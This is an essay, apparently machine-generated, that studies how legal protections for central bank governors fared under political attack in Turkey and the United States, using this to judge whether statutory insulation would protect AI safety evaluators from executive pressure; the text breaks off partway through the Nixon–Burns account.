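# Central bank independence under political attack, and what it predicts for AI safety evaluators

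## How the law protects a central bank, and what it means for protection to survive

A government worried about dangerous AI models can set up an evaluator, a body that tests models and reports whether they cross a danger threshold. A developer can make a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model that crosses one. Neither step burdens anyone much until the evaluator reports that a model from the country's leading developer has crossed the threshold. By then the executive may regard that developer as a national champion, a firm whose success it treats as a national interest. It may want a clearance instead, a finding that the model is below the threshold, so that work on it can continue. The executive probably appointed the evaluator's head and probably pays the staff. Would a law against dismissing the head over the finding change what happens next?

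AI evaluators are only a few years old, too new to show whether legal protection survives political attack. Few protected bodies have a record as long or as easy to measure as central banks. A central bank sets a country's short-term interest rates, and so influences inflation and employment. The government usually chooses its governor but then has to accept decisions that can lose it an election, and many governments have passed laws against their own interference. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scored such laws in up to 72 countries over four decades, and *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* (Romelli) later covered 154 countries from 1972 to 2017. Statisticians publish inflation every month and traders price currencies and government bonds every day, so the effects of an attack show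 up quickly. Attacks are also common. *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (Binder, 2019) found reports of political pressure on 39% of central banks at least once since 2010, and in over 90% of cases the politicians wanted looser monetary policy.

### Why governments tie their own hands over money

The standard explanation for why a government would give up control of interest rates is time inconsistency. A plan that is best when a government announces it may no longer be best when it is time to act, because people have meanwhile acted on the announcement. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated this with a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, and says it will not pay for dams. But everyone knows that once the houses stand, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them. So people build, and the army engineers then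 put up dams and levees. The government makes the best choice available at each moment, yet ends up worse off than if it had bound itself to refuse. The primer *Time Consistency* also applies the argument to taxes and to prudential regulation, the safety rules for banks.

With money the temptation is surprise inflation. Firms and workers settle wages and prices according to the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than that, unemployment falls for a while, and the government's debts shrink in real terms. Only the surprise brings these benefits, while inflation does harm whether or not anyone saw it coming. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the two effects into one formula for the cost to society in a given period:

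cost = (a/2) × π² − b × (π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, a measures how much inflation hurts, and b measures how much surprise inflation helps. Suppose a = 1 and b = 4. Each additional percentage point of inflation then brings a benefit of 4, whatever people expected, while the harm it adds grows with the inflation rate. The added harm equals the benefit at 4%, so a government free to choose will always choose 4%.

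| Situation | People expect | Government delivers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Broken promise | 0% | 4% | −8 |
| Free choice, which people foresee | 4% | 4% | 8 |
| Restraint that nobody believed | 4% | 0% | 16 |

The government would most like to promise zero inflation and then break the promise. People can work that out, so they expect 4% from the start, and the country gets the inflation with none of the benefit. The companion article, *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1983), finds the same unemployment as under a rule, with higher inflation. The worst outcome is in the last row of the table, where firms have agreed to wages that assume 4% inflation, prices stay flat, and people lose their jobs.

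A government's concern for its reputation can partly replace a rule. In Barro and Gordon's model, people who catch the government breaking its promise expect inflation at the free-choice rate for one period, then trust it again. With the numbers above, a government that gives next period's losses nine tenths the weight of today's can credibly promise inflation as low as about 0.2%. If it gives them only half the weight, perhaps because an election is close, the lowest credible promise is about 1.3%.

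Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) proposed giving the decision to a "conservative" central banker, who minds inflation more than society does. In the example, a banker who minds it twice as much (a = 2) chooses 2% inflation. People expect 2%, and society's loss falls from 8 to 2. The formula leaves out economic shocks, and without them a banker who cared only about inflation would do better still. When a large shock hits, however, such a banker would let employment swing too far, so Rogoff's ideal appointee puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

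This assumes that the government leaves the banker alone. Once people have settled their wages, the government would gain by overruling or replacing the banker, for the same reasons that made the appointment useful. *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) argues that contracts between governments and central banks do not remove the motive for inconsistency but "merely relocate it". Driffill and Rotondi, in *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, answered that replacing a central banker is costly, and that these costs let more economies sustain zero inflation than could without delegation. Bilbiie (2006) replied that the costs solve the problem only if the government is infinitely averse to changing the arrangement.

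These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Suppose that sacking the governor would impose a loss of 5 on the government, in the example's units. That won't deter the government from cheating when it would gain 8, but it will if the benefit of surprise is a little smaller (b = 3), because cheating then gains only 4.5. A finite penalty can therefore deter cheating in many cases, though not all. Delay is part of the penalty. In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* (1986), Rogoff took seriously the charge that a central bank is a "mere veil" for the government. He replied that even a charter the legislature can revoke is useful, provided that revoking it takes time, since surprise inflation brings gains only in the short run.

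*Why Do Institutions Matter?* (Lohmann, 2003) explains what else deters politicians from attacking a central bank. Politicians create central banks by passing a law and can abolish them the same way, so the law binds them only if others will punish them for breaking it. Lohmann calls this punishment an audience cost. Voters may turn against the government, unions and employers may write higher inflation into wage deals, investors may move their money abroad, and other politicians may stop cooperating. The law draws a line that all these people can see. Dismissing a governor for refusing to cut rates is much harder to deny than pressuring one in private.

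### The parts of legal independence

A central bank's legal independence consists of the protections its statute grants, including fixed terms, limits on dismissal, and control over its own decisions and budget. The provisions meant to keep an official's decisions out of the executive's reach are called statutory insulation, and each blocks a different means of influence.

| Part of the law | Protective version | What it blocks |
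|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The bank's board or the legislature picks the governor, and no minister can do it alone | Installing a loyalist |
| Term | Fixed, and longer than the electoral cycle | Replacing the governor after each election |
| Dismissal | For-cause protection: the executive may dismiss only for stated or serious reasons, not over policy disagreement | Firing a governor over interest rates, or threatening to |
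| Control of the instrument | The bank alone sets the interest rate and has the last word in a dispute | Overruling the decision while leaving the governor in place |
| Budget | The bank settles its own spending and its officials' pay | Starving the bank of staff or money |
| Lending to the government | A ban or a tight cap on loans to the treasury | Making the bank print money to cover a deficit |

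A gap in one row can undo the protections in the others. An eight-year term gives little protection if the president can end it at will, and protecting a governor from dismissal does little if the finance minister sets the interest rate. A rule that allows dismissal only for cause also leaves open who decides whether cause exists, and how quickly. Even without dismissing anyone, the executive can lawfully get its way by waiting for enough terms to expire and filling the vacancies.

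A central bank can control its instrument without choosing its own goal. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, a speech looking back over two decades, reports that inflation performance is likely to be better where the government sets the goal and the bank decides how to reach it. That division carries over easily to an AI safety evaluator. Elected politicians would define the danger threshold, and the evaluator would decide whether a given model had crossed it.

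Scholars who combine such provisions into a single score have done so for purposes other than predicting the outcome of a confrontation. The index that Cukierman and colleagues built gives half its weight to limits on lending to government and one twentieth to the rule on dismissal. Those weights may be reasonable for explaining inflation, but they are a poor guide to whether a president who wants to remove a governor will succeed.

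### Independence on paper and in practice

A body is actually independent if it decides against the executive's wishes when its mandate calls for it. Cukierman and colleagues give two reasons why actual independence can differ from legal independence. No statute can settle in advance who prevails in every dispute, so tradition or "power politics" fills the gaps. Even where the text is explicit, people may ignore it.

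Argentina shows how far practice can depart from the law. The law gave its central bank governor a four-year term, but by custom the governor offered to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed. Between 1950 and 1989 the average governor lasted about a year, without anyone having to break the law. The same authors scored central banks' legal independence in the 1980s on a scale from 0 to 1, giving the United States 0.48 and Turkey 0.46. Inflation averaged 5% a year in the United States and 41% in Turkey. The two economies differ in many ways besides their central banks, so the comparison proves little about cause, but it is a reason not to assume that governors behave as a country's statute suggests.

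Cukierman and colleagues open their article with a children's story that applies to legal protection. Frog puts some cookies in a box so that he and Toad will stop eating them, and Toad points out that they can open the box. Frog then ties the box with string and puts it on a high shelf, and Toad points out that they can climb the ladder. Toad is right each time, but they probably eat fewer cookies because of the barriers.

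### Three tests of whether protection survived

When an executive attacks a protected official, "independence survived" can mean that the official kept the post, that the official's decisions remained their own, or that outsiders still found those decisions credible. It helps to ask about each separately.

Whether an official keeps the post is the easiest kind of survival to check, but also the easiest to overrate, because an official can keep it by giving the executive what it wants. *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* used machine learning to classify more than 9,000 analyst reports and measure politicians' public pressure on central banks. Populist politicians were more likely than others to apply such pressure, unless financial markets held them back, and more likely to get concessions on interest rates. The article's bargaining model predicts that populists will often make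 a nominally independent bank comply without changing its legal status. Conversely, a government may force a governor out and find that the successor, or the rest of the board, votes as the governor did.

To judge whether an official's decisions stayed independent, one has to know what the official would have decided without the pressure. Minutes, dissenting votes, staff forecasts and the bank's earlier behaviour all help, but a governor who cuts rates when the president demands it may simply agree with the president.

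Outsiders' belief matters because the arrangement exists to secure it. In the numerical example, restraint that nobody believed produced a loss of 16, twice the loss with no commitment at all. Bond yields, the exchange rate and surveys of expected inflation reflect how far people believe a central bank. They can stop believing it even while the governor stays in office and decides honestly, if they think the next decision will go the other way. An evaluator could end up in the same position, because outsiders who suspect that the executive dictated one clearance have reason to discount the next, even if it is honest.

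### The conflicts that nobody sees

Famous fights between presidents and central bankers are a biased sample, because a governor who sees dismissal coming can give way early and leave no fight to record. Lohmann describes this as the normal outcome. The central banker accommodates the politician up to the point where giving in further would be as bad as dismissal, so the dismissal never happens, but the bank still gives in, "not all the time, and not all the way, but some." Lohmann considers some of this accommodation useful flexibility, but it also hides evidence about whether statutes work.

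Weingast and Moran faced the same difficulty in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, their 1982 study of the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition and consumer-protection agency. Observers had inferred from the scarcity of congressional hearings that Congress did not control the agency. Weingast and Moran pointed out that hearings would be just as scarce if Congress controlled it completely, since Congress would never need to punish it. They compared the agency's choice of cases from 1964 to 1976 with the political leanings of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. The agency brought a larger share of its cases under a consumer law that liberals favoured when the subcommittee was more liberal. Open conflict broke out in 1979, after an election had replaced most of the subcommittee with more conservative senators while the agency was still pursuing its old cases.

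*De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (2024) follows 118 central banks every quarter from 2010 and records whether each reportedly resisted political pressure or gave in to it. This catches some cases where a bank gave in and nobody was dismissed, but it misses pressure that nobody noticed or reported. Counting how often governors leave also misses compliance, because an obedient governor may stay for decades. Cukierman and colleagues suspected this had happened in Iceland, Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom, where governors changed very rarely between 1950 and 1989.

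The record consists mostly of cases where an official refused and an executive was willing to attack in public. It leaves out governors who quietly gave way, which makes protected officials look braver than they are. It also leaves out presidents who considered a dismissal but dropped the idea after looking at the statute and the likely reaction of investors, which makes statutes look weaker than they are. Nobody knows which group is larger.

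## Turkey's removal of central bank governors by decree

Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey's president, has attacked his central bank in public. Between July 2019 and February 2024, five governors left before their terms ended, about one a year. Erdoğan dismissed three of them. The central bank law allowed dismissal on only two narrow grounds, and he relied on neither. The for-cause protection remained law throughout, with no visible effect on who held the job.

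### What the statute allowed

*Türkiye Cumhuriyet Merkez Bankası Kanunu* (Resmî Gazete, 1970), the central bank law, has made price stability the bank's main aim since a 2001 amendment. The bank alone chooses its policy and instruments, but it sets the inflation target together with the government. Article 27 bars the governor from most outside jobs, from trading, and from owning shares in banks and companies. Article 28 allows the governor to be removed only for breaking those bans or becoming permanently unable to do the job, not for missing the inflation target or disagreeing with the president. Deputy governors have the same protection.

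The weak point is the dismissal procedure. Under Article 28, a dismissal follows the same steps as an appointment, so whoever appoints the governor also decides whether a ground for dismissal exists, without needing a court or committee to agree first.

Constitutional amendments that voters approved in 2017 replaced Turkey's parliamentary government with an executive presidency, which began when Erdoğan took the oath on 9 July 2018. Parliament had authorised the cabinet to adapt existing laws by decree-law, a decree with the rank of a statute, and the cabinet used this power to issue Decree-Law 703, which amended many laws. Central Banking's *Erdoğan tightens grip on central bank with sweeping decree* reported that it moved several powers over the bank from the prime minister or the cabinet to the president. The decree also repealed the paragraph under which the cabinet appointed the governor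 for five years, ended the deputy governors' five-year terms, and removed the governor's right to propose deputies, but it did not change Article 28.

Erdoğan removed Murat Çetinkaya, the governor since 2016, on 6 July 2019. The notice in the official gazette cited Additional Article 35 of Decree-Law 375 and Article 2 of Presidential Decree No. 3, according to Bianet, a Turkish news site. Both are general rules about senior officials, not part of the central bank law. Durmuş Yılmaz, a former governor, objected that a governor who does not resign can be removed only under the conditions in that law.

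### Whether the dismissals were lawful

The legal scholar Cem Tecimer set out the case against the dismissals in *“Is the Turkish Central Bank Independent?” as an Uninteresting Question* (Verfassungsblog, 2020). Presidential Decree No. 3 lets the president dismiss senior officials at will. But under the constitution, a statute prevails over a presidential decree where the two conflict, so Tecimer concludes that this decree cannot override Article 28.

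The decree-law is harder to argue against because it has the same rank as the central bank law. It allows the president to dismiss senior officials for the reasons in their own governing laws, and also for underperforming. Tecimer argues that Article 28 still prevails, because it deals specifically with the central bank governor and a specific rule prevails over a general one. A president who wanted to dismiss governors freely should therefore have had Article 28 amended.

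The government's reading starts from Article 104 of the constitution, which gives the president the job of appointing and dismissing senior officials. Presidential Decree No. 3 sets out how. Justice minister Yılmaz Tunç and presidential adviser Mehmet Uçum defended the president's powers on this basis in Hürriyet Daily News' *Top court's ruling won't affect presidential powers, says minister*. Tecimer had already pointed out that Article 104 does not mention firing at will. A government lawyer could add that a later rule normally prevails over an earlier one of equal rank, and the clause on underperformance is much newer than Article 28, which dates from 1970.

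Tecimer's argument seems stronger. Article 28 allows a governor to be dismissed "only" on its two grounds, and the word would mean nothing if a president could add underperformance to the list. Still, no court reinstated any of the governors.

Tecimer offers two explanations for why nobody amended Article 28. The government may have stopped caring whether its actions looked legal, or its lawyers may have missed the article in the rush to the new system. Tecimer adds that passing a law is harder than issuing a decree, even with a compliant parliament, because opposition members can still protest.

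The amendments listed in Resmî Gazete make it hard to believe that parliament left Article 28 unchanged by oversight after 2019. On 17 July 2019, eleven days after Çetinkaya's removal and with the legal objections widely reported, parliament amended the central bank law to give the treasury most of the reserve funds that the bank had set aside from past profits. It did not change Article 28. Parliament amended the law again in January 2022, after two more dismissals, and again left the article as it was. The government had the votes and a suitable bill, so it probably saw no need to change the article.

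### Three dismissals, a transfer and a resignation

In June 2024 the newspaper Business Recorder reported that Erdoğan had "fired five bank governors over the last five years", but that count combines different kinds of cases.

| Governor | Left office | How | Policy rate | Latest annual inflation | Lira when markets reopened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya | 6 July 2019 | Dismissed | 24% | 16% | Fell about 2% |
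| Murat Uysal | 7 November 2020 | Dismissed | 10.25% | 12% | Rose about 5% |
| Naci Ağbal | 20 March 2021 | Dismissed | 19% | 16% | Fell by up to 15%, then recovered about half |
| Şahap Kavcıoğlu | 9 June 2023 | Moved to head the banking regulator | 8.5% | 40% | Continued an earlier slide |
| Hafize Gaye Erkan | 2 February 2024 | Resigned | 45% | 65% | Barely moved |

Çetinkaya had kept the policy rate at 24% since the currency crisis of 2018. Central Banking's *Turkish governor is dismissed after clash with president* cites local reports that Erdoğan told officials of his party he had dismissed Çetinkaya for ignoring demands to cut the rate. Uysal, the deputy who took over, promised to run policy independently. Less than three weeks later the bank made the kind of cut Erdoğan wanted, lowering the rate by 4.25 percentage points, and by May 2020 the rate was down to 8.25%.

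Uysal's dismissal is more puzzling, because most observers considered him the more obedient of the two. Tecimer suggests that Uysal may have changed his mind, but thinks it more likely that a loyal governor was not enough to make the whole bank submissive. The bank had its own precedents and conventions, and agency heads rarely have the interest or the power to manage every detail.

Staff may well have resisted, but there is little sign of it in the interest rate record. Under Uysal the rate fell by almost 16 points in ten months, as Erdoğan had wanted. By November 2020 the lira had lost roughly 30% of its value against the dollar since the start of the year, and the bank had only just begun to raise rates again. Erdoğan then replaced Uysal with Ağbal, a former finance minister, who raised the rate to 15% within two weeks. Uysal appears to have lost his job over the results of a policy that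 Erdoğan had wanted, in which case complying did not protect him either.

Berat Albayrak, the finance minister and Erdoğan's son-in-law, resigned the day after the dismissal. Tecimer thinks Albayrak was partly reacting to it, and takes this as a sign that disputes inside a government can make such moves more politically damaging even when they don't prevent them. The lira rose after the two departures, probably because investors expected higher interest rates and were glad to see Albayrak go.

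Ağbal raised the rate further, to 19%, on 18 March 2021. Erdoğan dismissed him just over a day later, when Ağbal had been governor for four months, as Central Banking's *Turkish president fires third central bank governor in a row* reported. This time the lira collapsed when trading resumed. Lohmann's audience cost should have been most likely to stop Erdoğan here, because the punishment was immediate and everyone could see what had caused it, but he did not bring Ağbal back.

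Kavcıoğlu, a former member of parliament for Erdoğan's party, served for more than two years and delivered the low rates his predecessor had refused. In October 2021 Erdoğan also dismissed three other members of the committee that sets the rate, including two deputy governors who had the same protection under Article 28 as the governor. Erdoğan later replaced Kavcıoğlu before the governor's term ended, but gave him another senior post the same day. His removal also shows the president's control over the office, but it was hardly a punishment for defiance.

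Erkan, previously a bank executive in the United States, resigned after newspaper reports that her father had interfered in the central bank's staffing. She denied the reports and said she was the target of a smear campaign. She does not seem to have resigned over monetary policy. Fatih Karahan, the deputy who succeeded her, raised the rate from 45% to 50% the following month.

Only Çetinkaya and Ağbal clearly lost their posts for keeping interest rates higher than the president wanted. Those two dismissals were enough for every later governor to know that refusing the president could mean losing the job.

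### What low interest rates cost

Under Kavcıoğlu the bank kept the rate at 19% until September 2021, then cut it four months in a row, to 14%. Inflation was already 19% and rising when the cuts began. The lira fell from under 9 to the dollar before the first cut to more than 18 on 20 December. That evening the government promised to compensate people who kept their savings in lira if the currency fell further. The lira partly recovered, but the promise was the main reason the central bank lost 818 billion lira in 2023.

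Official inflation reached 36% in December 2021 and peaked at 85.5% in October 2022. At the peak, the central bank's policy rate was 10.5%, and the bank was still cutting it. Anyone who could borrow near that rate faced a negative real interest rate.

Turkey would have had high inflation in 2022 under any governor, because energy prices had soared after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But the same shock hit the euro area, where inflation peaked at 10.6% in the same month as Turkey's. Most of the difference must have had domestic causes.

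Economists usually hold that when inflation rises, a central bank must raise its interest rate by more than the rise in inflation. Otherwise borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, people spend more, and inflation climbs further. *Exchange Rate and Inflation under Weak Monetary Policy* (Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Lee, 2023) finds that Turkey stopped following this rule and eventually cut rates as inflation rose.

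The effects of an interest rate decision are usually hard to isolate because central banks react to the same economy they influence. In Turkey the push for low rates came largely from the president's beliefs, which makes it closer to an experiment. The article finds that a standard economic model accounts for the broad course of inflation and the exchange rate under such a policy. This is good evidence that the policy did much of the damage, but it doesn't show how much of the inflation came from dismissing governors, since a compliant governor might have cut rates without any dismissals.

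Erdoğan's beliefs also matter for the theory of why governments protect central banks. Barro and Gordon model a government that knows loose money brings inflation, but Erdoğan had argued for years that high interest rates cause it. A president who believes this expects a dismissal to lower inflation, so the threat of inflation won't deter him. He can still learn from the results, but Turkey's experience suggests this may take years. Voters did not force him to learn either; they re-elected him in May 2023, seven months after inflation peaked.

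### High rates under the same law

After the election Erdoğan changed course. The bank had spent so much foreign currency defending the lira that its net reserves were negative. He brought back Mehmet Şimşek, a former finance minister whom investors trusted, and made Erkan governor. By March 2024 she and Karahan had raised the policy rate from 8.5% to 50%. Business Recorder reported that the higher rates brought back foreign investors and increased domestic demand for the lira. Inflation still reached 75% in May 2024 before it began to fall.

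The central bank's legal independence did not change during these events. Article 28 had the same wording when Kavcıoğlu was cutting rates while inflation rose as when Karahan was holding them at 50%, and Decree-Law 703 was in force throughout. An index based on statutes would score both periods the same.

The reversal is not good evidence of actual independence either. Erdoğan had chosen the people who raised rates, and he let them do it. Only a governor who refused a clear demand to cut rates, and kept both the job and the policy, would show that anything had changed. No such confrontation has happened in public since 2023. Erdoğan may now accept the economists' advice, or the bank may have avoided decisions he would not tolerate.

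### The Constitutional Court's ruling

The opposition had challenged Decree-Law 703 soon after it appeared. The ruling, Anayasa Mahkemesi (2024), has a 2018 case number and names three leading deputies of the Republican People's Party, the main opposition party, among the applicants. The Constitutional Court decided the case on 7 December 2023 and published the decision on 4 June 2024, after all five governors had left office.

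According to the notes in Resmî Gazete, the court annulled the repeal of the central bank law's old rules on appointments and terms, for the governor in Article 25 and for the deputies in Article 29. It had nothing to annul in Article 28, because Decree-Law 703 had never changed that article. These changes to the central bank law were narrower than newspapers suggested when they reported that the court had taken away the president's power to sack central bank governors.

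The court's reasons were also mostly procedural. According to the Constitutional Court of Türkiye's *Press Release concerning the Decision Annulling Certain Provisions of Decree-Law no. 703* (2024), the main ground was that the cabinet had gone beyond what parliament authorised. Parliament had allowed it to adapt laws to the new constitution, but many provisions did something else. Others dealt with rights that no decree-law may regulate. The court struck down some provisions for their content, but the examples in the press release concern local government, and it does not mention the central bank. A government that loses on grounds like these can usually pass the same rule again as an ordinary law.

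The court gave parliament 12 months to do so, Business Recorder reported. The official text of the central bank law dates the annulment to 4 June 2024, with no delay. The discrepancy made no practical difference, because Erdoğan dismissed no governor during that year.

The government denied that it had lost anything important. On the day of publication, the president's communications office denied that the court had revoked his power to appoint the governor, according to Medya News. Central Banking's *Turkish court challenges president over governor dismissals* reported that Uçum went further and said Erdoğan could still dismiss governors. Tunç's defence a few days later was mostly about appointments, which are easier to justify than the early removals in dispute, since few people deny that a president may choose a governor.

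Parliament left the work until shortly before the deadline. In April 2025, three deputies from Erdoğan's party proposed a bill to turn annulled parts of Decree-Law 703 into ordinary law (Aldemir, Kocacık and Gülsoy, 2025, *Bazı Kanunlar ile 375 sayılı Kanun Hükmünde Kararnamede Değişiklik Yapılmasına Dair Kanun*). According to its explanatory note, the bill repeats many of them word for word. It also amends Decree-Law 375, which contains the underperformance clause that Erdoğan had used against Çetinkaya, though it is unclear whether parliament changed or renewed that clause.

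The budget committee took up a fourth package of this kind on 22 May 2025. It opened at 10.05 and passed the bill before closing at 21.44, according to the minutes in TBMM's *Plan ve Bütçe Komisyonu Tutanak Dergisi* (2025). Rahmi Aşkın Türeli, an opposition deputy, complained that the government had wasted most of the time the court had given it and then crammed the work into the last month. He also argued that the packages fixed only the form of the provisions. The court had seen no need to examine the content of many provisions once it had found that the cabinet lacked authority to issue them, so passing them again left any conflict between their content and the constitution in place. Erhan Usta, another opposition deputy, predicted that the court would annul some of them a second time.

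Parliament did not use the opportunity to settle the governor's position in the central bank law. As of July 2026, the law's table of amendments shows no new legislation on Articles 25, 28 or 29. Article 28 still has its two grounds for removal, and Presidential Decree No. 3 is still in use. Erdoğan appointed two deputy governors in February 2026 (Yeni Şafak, *President Erdoğan appoints Ozkul and Kara as central bank deputies*, 2026), and the official notice cited both Article 29 and the decree, according to the state broadcaster TRT World. The central bank's 2025 annual report (CBRT, *Governing Bodies*) gives the governor and deputies four-year terms, although the rules whose repeal the court annulled had set five-year terms.

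The court had ruled against the president over the bank once before, with similarly limited effect. In May 2020 a presidential decree allowed lecturers at state universities to sit on the bank's board, and Elif Haykır Hobikoğlu, the daughter of a deputy from a party allied with Erdoğan, joined the board soon afterwards. The court later annulled the decree, Bianet reported. At the end of 2025 she was still on the board and on the committee that sets interest rates, according to the CBRT. Her later terms may have had a different legal basis, but the ruling evidently did not remove her permanently.

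The 2024 ruling has some value. If Erdoğan dismissed another governor tomorrow, that governor would have a better case than Çetinkaya had, and investors could cite a court decision. But the judges took more than five years to decide, and a central bank can do a great deal of damage in that time. They also did not rule that Article 28 must be applied as written, which would have helped a governor most.

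### Where Turkey stands in late 2026

Karahan is still governor in December 2026, after 34 months in the post, the longest tenure since Çetinkaya's. Inflation is far below its 2024 peak. It was 30.08% in November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye’s annual inflation at 30.08 percent*, but the average over the previous twelve months was 31.13%, so it has fallen little in the past year.

In November the bank raised its inflation targets from 15% to 21% for the end of 2027 and from 9% to 13.5% for the end of 2028, according to Gulf Times' *Turkish central bank raises inflation forecasts, pledges tight policy* (2026). Karahan blamed supply problems caused by geopolitical events and said the new targets did not signal easier policy. A month earlier the bank had cut its policy rate by one point, to 36%, after holding it at the previous five meetings because of the war in Iran. The rate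 is still about six points above inflation, a much tighter stance than in 2021 or 2022. The published decisions are consistent with the bank gradually giving in to political pressure, but also with it responding sensibly to the war.

The lira trades at about 50 to the dollar, compared with less than 6 when Erdoğan dismissed Çetinkaya. It has lost almost nine tenths of its value in just over seven years, and most of that loss came before the return to high rates in 2023.

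Turkey's monetary policy has recovered faster than public trust in the central bank. *Households’ 12-month-ahead inflation expectations ease in November* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) describes a central bank survey in which households expected inflation of 43% in a year's time, while market participants expected 24%. Households in most countries overestimate inflation, so only part of this gap reflects distrust of the bank. But the households' figure is more than twice the bank's target for the end of 2027. If workers bargain for wages on the assumption that prices will rise by 43%, Karahan has to keep interest rates higher for longer than if they believed him. *Central Bank to maintain tight policy, Karahan says* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports his admission that expectations have improved less than the bank had hoped at the start of the year.

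## Presidential pressure on the Federal Reserve without dismissal, 1951 to 1984

The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, has a removal rule much like Turkey's. Its seven governors, including the chair, serve fixed terms, and the Federal Reserve Act lets the president remove them only "for cause". The governors and some of the twelve regional Reserve Bank heads form the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which steers interest rates. Between 1951 and 1984 no president dismissed a governor, and Congress did not change the removal rule. Presidents still pressed for the interest rates they wanted, and Richard Nixon probably got them.

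### Truman's appointee

During and after the Second World War, the Fed held down interest rates on government bonds so that the government could borrow cheaply. Congress had taken the Treasury secretary off the Fed's board in 1935, but for the next 16 years the Treasury in effect decided monetary policy. By early 1951 the Korean War was pushing up prices. The Fed wanted to stop holding down rates, and President Harry Truman wanted it to continue. In March the two sides agreed to the Treasury-Fed Accord, which left the Fed free to set interest rates for its own purposes.

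Thomas McCabe, the Fed's chair during the dispute, had lost the administration's confidence and resigned that month. Truman replaced him with William McChesney Martin, the Treasury official who had negotiated the Accord for the government. Martin acted independently, although his appointment had made it look as if the Treasury had captured the Fed after losing the argument. He later recounted that Truman passed him on a New York street and said one word to him, "Traitor". Hetzel writes in *From the Treasury-Fed Accord to the Mid-1960s* that the Fed under Martin used its freedom to create a new kind of monetary regime.

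The Accord sharply increased the Fed's actual independence in 1951, but it did not change the Fed's legal independence because it was an agreement between two agencies, not an act of Congress.

### Johnson and Martin

In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson was paying for the Vietnam War and large domestic programmes after cutting taxes, and Fed chairman William McChesney Martin expected inflation. Johnson asked Martin to wait for the January budget before raising interest rates, but he was hiding the cost of the war. Martin learned from private talks with Senator Richard Russell that war spending was running about 25% above the official figures (Fessenden, *1965*, 2016). On 3 December the board voted 4–3 to raise the discount rate, the rate at which the Fed lends to banks, from 4% to 4.5%.

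Johnson wanted to fire Martin. In a recorded phone call, he told his Treasury secretary to find a "tough guy" for the job, according to Marketplace's *A president and his Fed chair clash. Sound familiar?* (2020). An adviser, whom Marketplace does not name, then told Johnson that a president can't fire a Fed chair just for disagreeing with him. No court had settled what counts as cause for removal at the Fed, but Johnson did not try. This is a rare documented case of a president who wanted to remove a central banker and gave up because of the law. Wright Patman, the House banking committee's chairman and Johnson's ally on this question, had called on Martin to "ease himself out" so that Johnson could appoint someone more sympathetic (Patman, 1965).

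Johnson could then only try persuasion, so he summoned Martin and other officials to his Texas ranch and accused Martin of running a rapier into him. The historian Gary Richardson told Marketplace that Johnson also shoved Martin against a wall, though nobody recorded the encounter. Martin replied that the Federal Reserve Act made the board responsible for interest rates and that its decision had to be final. The two men then faced reporters with no sign of hostility, according to Time's *The Administration*, and the rate increase remained in place.

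Martin did refuse, but he had less freedom to act than the story suggests. He had wanted to act earlier in the year but held back because he lacked a majority. Sherman Maisel, whom Johnson appointed in 1965, had strengthened the group that favoured low rates. Martin would have lost the December vote if Johnson had replaced one member of the majority with another such governor, which he could have done lawfully by waiting for a vacancy.

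Martin later gave way in return for a promise of help, which seems to have moved him further than shouting did. In early 1967 the Fed cut the discount rate back to 4%, on the understanding that Johnson would push a tax increase through Congress. The tax increase made no headway until the spring of 1968. In 1969 Martin told Congress that the Fed had been "unwilling to take any real risks". By Fessenden's figures, inflation averaged 1.5% a year from 1952 to 1965 and 4.5% from 1966. Marketplace suggests that Martin avoided raising rates for two years to prevent another scene like the one at the ranch. The dates don't quite fit, because the Fed squeezed bank credit in the summer of 1966 and began raising the discount rate again in the autumn of 1967.

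### Nixon and Burns

In March 1960 the economist Arthur Burns warned Nixon, then vice president, that the economy was likely to weaken before the November election. Burns urged looser credit and more government spending. The cabinet refused, unemployment rose, and Nixon lost to John F. Kennedy. Nixon blamed his defeat on the economy and resented Martin for keeping money tight.

When Nixon became president in 1969, he let Martin finish his term and employed Burns as a White House adviser until the chairmanship opened in early 1970. The statute prohibited none of this. Burns was an eminent economist as well as a loyal Republican and a friend of Nixon's. Abrams (2006), in *How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns*, quotes the recollection of John Ehrlichman, a Nixon aide, that the president spoke to Burns about "the myth of the autonomous Fed" and said Burns should pass messages through Ehrlichman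 for the sake of appearances.

Nixon began secretly recording his conversations in 1971. There were no official transcripts of the conversations about monetary policy, so Abrams made them from the tapes at the National Archives, leaving gaps where the sound was too poor. Abrams told Childs and Malone (2025) that everyone else had been interested in Watergate. The federal funds rate in the table is the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight.

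| Date | Conversation | Federal funds rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October 1971 | Nixon tells Burns he doesn't want to "go out of town fast". Burns says banks have plenty of money to lend and predicts a recovery | 5.3% |
| 10 November 1971 | Burns phones to report a cut in the discount rate to 4.75% | 4.9% |
| 10 December 1971 | Burns reports a further cut to 4.5% and says he wants the FOMC to be more aggressive | 4.6% |
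| 14 February 1972 | Nixon tells aides that "war is going to be declared" if Burns does not come around | 3.4% |

In the December call Nixon advised Burns to "kick 'em in the rump a little", meaning the FOMC. Four days later the committee voted unanimously for easier money, but two members recorded their reluctance and the vice chair, Alfred Hayes, urged great caution. By then, only four of the twelve Reserve Banks had adopted the lower discount rate.

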